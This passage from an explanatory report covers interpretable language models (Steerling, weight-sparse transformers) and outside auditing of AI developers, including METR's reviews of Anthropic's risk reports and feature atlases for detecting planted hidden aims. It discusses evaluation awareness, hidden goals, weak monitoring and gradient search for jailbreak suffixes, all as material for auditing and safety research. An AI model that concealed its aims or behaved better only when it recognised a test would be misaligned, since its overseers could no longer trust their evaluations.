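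By this measure, about 11 percent of the final model's predictions comes from the residual. The share that doesn't come from named concepts is larger, because the other 89.3 percent includes unknown concepts. In the example, "football" accounts for only 57 percent. The final model can use up to 128 unknown concepts on each token, compared with 32 known ones, so the unknown concepts' share could be substantial.

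Absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the known concepts contribute 10, the unknown ones −10 and the residual 1, the module's share is 20/21, or 95 percent, even though the final score equals the residual's contribution.

Training without a residual would close this gap, but when the team tried it on a model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. According to Guide Labs, removing the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because Steerling had a residual while it was learning, and its training randomly dropped parts of that residual.

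These percentages describe only the last step. The 32 transformer layers that compute h are as opaque as those in other models, and the concept module has only about 4 percent of the parameters. A user can see that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not why the model activated "football". Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

The named concepts were also unreliable as controls at first. After the main stage of training, about a third of those tested did not activate at any steering strength. The team then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised its combined score for expressing a concept in fluent text from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

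### Performance against ordinary models

The table combines benchmark averages from Madsen and colleagues with training compute estimates from Guide Labs' summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Training compute | Base model, 7 benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, 6 benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
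| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of these models on average and beats those with comparable compute. The first claim is roughly right for the base models. The second leaves out LLaDA, another diffusion model, which scores ten points higher with about twice the compute. After instruction tuning, LLaDA's lead grows to 21 points. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so Steerling is much further behind the best models of 2026.

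Readability may not be the main cause of the gap. The team found that it had masked too much text late in training, which hurt the model's general knowledge, and had included too little mathematics and code. A fairer test of the concept module compares models that differ only in whether they have one. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs over a thousandfold range of compute and found that the module slightly reduced performance, by an amount that did not grow with scale.

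Readable models' improvement with scale is encouraging, but the smallest models make it look steeper. At 10 million parameters, the concept module makes up about 89 percent of the model, which puts small readable models at an unusual disadvantage. The paper acknowledges this bias. Steerling's actual loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 forecast from the small models.

Steerling's main training run used 320 graphics processors for about three weeks, far less computing than a leading model needs. Steerling also had no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train leading models. Even its short instruction tuning raised Guide Labs' measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts from 1.55 to 2.86. Longer training for other goals might increase this overlap further.

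### Concept leakage

A named concept can carry information that its name does not indicate, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

This is possible because an activation can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in articles about men and 0.6 in articles about women, and at full strength it favours "he" over "she" by 2 points. It then contributes 1.8 points for men and 1.2 for women. If the rest of the model favours "she" by 1.5 points, the model as a whole favours "he" by 0.3 for men and "she" by 0.3 for women. The calculation correctly attributes the difference to "sports", but a reader would not learn from it that the concept's activation encodes gender.

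To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's activations with the correct labels during training. A label is only 0 or 1, so it can't carry extra information the way an activation of 0.9 or 0.6 can. But no labels are available when the model is in use, so the team eventually had to remove them. In a test on a smaller model, removing them too early caused the fit between the concepts' names and the words they promote to stall at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the labels were kept half the time.

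In Steerling itself, the fit did not fall when the team later removed the labels. This is reassuring about the concepts' directions, but the measure doesn't include activations, so it would not detect the leak in the "sports" example. The label-prediction error of 0.002 is not much help either, because most concepts are absent from any given passage and low errors are easy to get. With about eight labels per passage, giving every concept the same tiny probability would produce an error of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts is better evidence that the activations follow the labels, but it doesn't rule out extra information. A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict gender from the known concepts' activations alone and check whether it does better than one trained only on the labels.

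The company made all these measurements itself. A forum post also called *Steerling-8B* objects that training concept activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts do not cause its decisions. This objection is too strong, because the concepts contribute to the score that selects each word. But concepts could contribute to the score and still have misleading names. Even without leakage, the model could use information that the named concepts do not reveal, because it also has 101,196 unknown concepts and a residual.

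### Why fewer connections give smaller circuits

OpenAI's approach simplifies the computation and leaves people to name the parts afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

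In an ordinary network, a neuron can read from every entry, or *channel*, of the residual stream, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of channels without penalty. In a weight-sparse network, each neuron has only a few connections, and reading a concept spread over many channels would use too many of them. Training therefore tends to put a concept in one place.

To test this, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer (e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86). Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted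 code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without it.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model has to choose the closing mark.

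Suppose, as an invented example, that the attention score is 4 for the opening mark and 0 for each of three other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 95 percent, of the attention. If the second neuron's value is +1, the head passes on about +0.95 and the model outputs a double mark. If the value is −1, the head passes on about −0.95 and the model outputs a single mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then applies a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers predicted the error before they had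 seen it, which is strong evidence that they had understood the circuit.

Tracing a circuit without a task to start from would be harder. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels alone have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues also found that some parts serve several purposes, especially in more complex tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

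### The price of sparsity

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, because there are more places to put those weights. But the team had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. If that ratio held at Steerling's size, an equally capable sparse model would need 16 million to 161 million GPU-hours. Better software could reduce the computation needed, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones or to reach the level of leading models.

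The researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate its activations into those of an existing model and back. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect. They suggest building bridges only for narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole leading model.

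### Does Rudin's argument hold for language models?

Rudin's rule applies when an interpretable model performs as well as the black box. Neither design meets that condition yet for general-purpose language models. Steerling performs worse than several ordinary models of its size, and weight-sparse transformers have been readable only on tasks far simpler than those people use chatbots for.

The rule is more useful for specific decisions. A court that wants to predict reoffending needs a system for only that task, and a few simple rules might be as accurate as a language model that reads the whole case file. If the language model turns out to be more accurate, the court could still use it only to extract facts, such as the number of prior offences, and then apply readable rules to those facts to make the prediction. A defendant could then check both the facts and the rules, even without being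 able to see how the model extracted the facts.

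## What outside auditors are allowed to see: METR's review of Anthropic

Most of what people know about the internal features of Claude comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can check such findings only with the access the developer chooses to give them. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For this review, METR saw only an internal version of Anthropic's report.

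### Levels of access

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) adds a third kind of access to black-box and white-box access. This *outside-the-box* access covers context such as the training data. A developer can also offer a level of access between black-box and white-box by keeping the weights and running tools on the auditor's behalf.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
| --- | --- |
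| Prompts and replies | Test behaviour and question the model |
| Activations, or tools that the developer runs | Use probes, existing feature dictionaries and lenses on chosen prompts, and steer if the developer allows changes to activations |
| Full weights | Do all of this independently, train new dictionaries, calculate gradients and train the model further |
| Training data, code and internal documents | Search for the source of a behaviour and check how the developer ran its own tests |

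The last kind of access can be valuable without the others. In Anthropic's blind auditing game, training data helped more clearly than internal features did. Even with full weights, an auditor who lacks an earlier snapshot of the model cannot look for features that grew during training. Some methods, such as natural language autoencoders, may also require more computing power than an outside auditor has.

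Diakopoulos argues that the level of access should match the question the auditor is trying to answer. For example, an auditor needs the weights to find out whether further training would remove a model's safeguards. An auditor examining a product built on another company's model may need access from both companies.

### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so good results on those inputs are weak evidence about the rest. When the auditor finds a failure, the outputs alone may not show its cause, which makes it hard to judge whether a fix has worked.

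White-box access also speeds up the search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has to improve an ending by trial and error. An auditor with access to the weights can use one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of all 2 million ways to change a single token (20 × 100,000), then test the most promising ones. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts did not bring out.

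Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason for auditors to want access to more than outputs. Anthropic was able to suppress this recognition in Sonnet 4.5 and measure how the model's behaviour changed. An auditor who can only send prompts cannot do this, and may record better behaviour than the model would show outside a test.

In later experiments reported in AuditBench, the tools that helped an AI auditor most did not use activations. One of these tools had the model write the user's messages, which ordinary chat services usually do not allow. The result therefore still supports giving auditors more access than the public has, but it gives less support to the idea that activations should be auditors' most urgent request.

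### Weights, secrets and possible remedies

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitors and train away its refusals. Documents about training could help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

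Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal remedies. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and build an interface that runs white-box tests for auditors and returns the results. The developer could also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, or require them by contract to keep what they learn secret.

An interface protects the weights best, but the auditor has to trust the developer to run the same model that customers use and to return its activations unaltered. Auditors who work on the developer's premises can check more of this themselves, but they also learn things they may not be free to publish.

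### What METR concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal and that a severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely.

Anthropic supports the claim about unknown misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. These are not fully independent, because Anthropic's confidence in the earlier models also depends partly on alignment assessments. A flaw that such assessments tend to miss would weaken the evidence from both the earlier models and the current assessment. The report lists as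 a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

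This reason matters because it may not hold for the next model. As a rough illustration, a catastrophe requires that a model has a dangerous aim, that it is capable enough to act on it, and that the safeguards fail:

risk = P(dangerous aim) × P(capable enough) × P(safeguards fail)

Multiplying hypothetical probabilities of 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent gives a risk of 0.05 percent. If the chance that a later model is capable enough rises from 1 percent to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5 percent, fifty times as high. A developer who relied on better alignment or safeguards would have more reason to expect the risk to stay low.

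Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. To see why this is a serious criticism, suppose there is a 10 percent chance the risk is high, and that an assessment reports "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low.

| Chance of reporting "low" when the risk is high | Chance that the risk is high after a report of "low" |
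| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1% |
| 70% | 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 8% |

The second assessment hardly changes people's original estimate of 10 percent, though its conclusion could still be correct.

METR saw some evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, including examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review was useful here because even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake.

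METR could not independently check Anthropic's evidence from model internals in this review because it relied solely on a written report. Anthropic's alignment assessments have included such evidence since Sonnet 4.5. METR could assess how Anthropic described and used a finding about a feature, but it would have needed access to the model to test whether the feature was labeled correctly or whether steering with it had the reported effect.

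Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

### Earlier reviews

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, with more material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and was concerned that evaluation awareness weakened the alignment assessment. Direct access to activations could help an outside reviewer examine this concern, because a model may not write down that it recognizes a test.

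In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields.

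Both this review and the one in October accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Both accepted it mainly because the models were not capable enough. Without seeing inside a model, outsiders can at least partly test its capabilities, but it is much harder for them to test whether a capable model has a hidden aim.

### More access and more redactions

On 15 October, five days before METR's review came out, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR had agreed to write the review before this announcement and wrote it without the new access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. This is close to the on-site access that Casper and colleagues proposed, and could in principle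 let outsiders repeat an interpretability experiment with the tools Anthropic's own researchers use.

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, adds that tests should be repeatable. Tests based on a model's internals are especially hard to repeat, because a second team would need the same model, the same layer and often the same feature dictionary.

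METR published its first results from a high-access assessment in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

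In October, the public could read everything METR had written, but METR had seen only one document. METR saw much more in November, but readers had to take a large part of its reasoning on trust. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the missing details more important, because another qualified group might have read the same evidence differently.

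More access can still lead to a more precise judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and a large amount of other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. Giving several independent groups the same access and having each publish its conclusion would reduce the dependence on trust. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but has not said that they will all examine the same questions.

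### What the rules require

The access described above depends on agreements between Anthropic and its evaluators. The main rules for the industry do not guarantee anything similar.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. After releasing a model, the developer should normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and the reasoning that these versions write. The developer can provide this access through an interface, on its premises, on its own hardware or by publishing the weights. This improves on ordinary public access because a version with few safeguards makes it easier to measure what a model can do, but the provision does not specifically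 include access to activations.

Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines at first, but in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

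| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for these controls and try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping its commitments |

Only one of these commitments concerns outside auditors, and it requires a company to hire one. Stan notes that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. The list also does not mention weights, activations or training data, or what an auditor may publish. A company could meet the December deadline whether its auditors have free access to its systems or read only documents that the company has selected.

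### Reference feature atlases

Even an auditor with full access has to learn each model's features from scratch. Feature 4,000 in one sparse autoencoder does not correspond to feature 4,000 in another, so the auditor cannot easily tell whether a suspicious feature is unique to one model or common to all. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, July 2026) proposed a shared dictionary that auditors could interpret once and reuse for every new model.

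The *atlas* extends the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models. Its encoder E reads the activations of several reference models on the same text and computes a single list of feature strengths f. Each reference model i has its own decoder D_i, which turns these strengths into that model's activation:

f = E(h₁, …, h_k) and ĥ_i = D_i f

To add a new model, the auditor leaves the encoder unchanged and fits only a new decoder D. The auditor then knows how strongly the new model uses each feature that people have already labelled, and can compare it with the reference models feature by feature. Whatever the atlas fails to rebuild is the residual:

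r = h − D f

Wu and Che train a second sparse autoencoder on this residual to find features the atlas does not cover. Suppose the atlas gives "legal language" a strength of 2 and "French" a strength of 1, and the new model's directions for them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The atlas predicts the activation (2, 1). If the real activation is (2, 4), the residual is (0, 3). The strengths come only from the reference models, so a concept that only the new model represents should end up in the residual.

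The researchers used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen2.5, each with 65,536 features, then added the missing model to each. Because each omitted model was a reference model in the other atlas, the results give a rough idea of how much was lost by leaving it out.

| Model | Variance not explained, as a reference model | Variance not explained, as a new model | Rise in loss, as a reference model | Rise in loss, as a new model |
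| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 59% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 73% | 0.05 | 1.04 |

The rise in loss measures how much worse the model predicts text when the atlas's reconstruction replaces its real activation. When Qwen is not among the reference models, the atlas clearly misses something important about it. But even when Qwen is included, the atlas leaves about half of Qwen's variance unexplained. Many features in the residual may therefore be ordinary ones that the atlas reconstructs badly, so an auditor should not assume they are unique to the new model.

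To test whether the residual reveals hidden aims, Wu and Che trained small additions to both models that made them promote an invented dessert brand, ancient astronomy's theory of epicycles or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs of the ranking test, the feature for the planted aim ranked first in the residual dictionary. Intervening on the residual features reduced the planted behaviour to zero for every aim in both models. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder trained for the same task did not achieve this.

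These aims are unusually easy to find, since ordinary models rarely promote epicycles. A tendency to flatter users would be harder to find, because the reference models probably have it too. The atlas would then reconstruct the feature well, and the residual would show little of it. The auditor would have to notice that the new model uses a common feature more than the others do.

The researchers also examined Qwen without planting anything in it. The residual contained features for emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments for limiting individual rights. Steering with these features changed how often Qwen refused political prompts and how often it used law-and-order arguments, while 100 unrelated test prompts showed no change. Wu and Che present this as a finding about Qwen relative to four reference models. With different reference models, some of the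 same features might have appeared in the atlas instead.

An auditor needs no training data to add a model to an atlas. Activations from one layer are enough to compare features, but steering also requires the ability to change those activations. In principle, a developer could keep its weights private. The auditor would compute the feature strengths from the open reference models and send them to the developer, who would fit the new decoder on its own servers. The auditor would still have to trust the activations the developer used.

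Leading models can do many things that open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters cannot, so their residuals would probably contain many harmless new features along with any dangerous ones. An atlas built from several leading models would be more useful, but competing developers would have to let someone collect activations from all of them on the same text.
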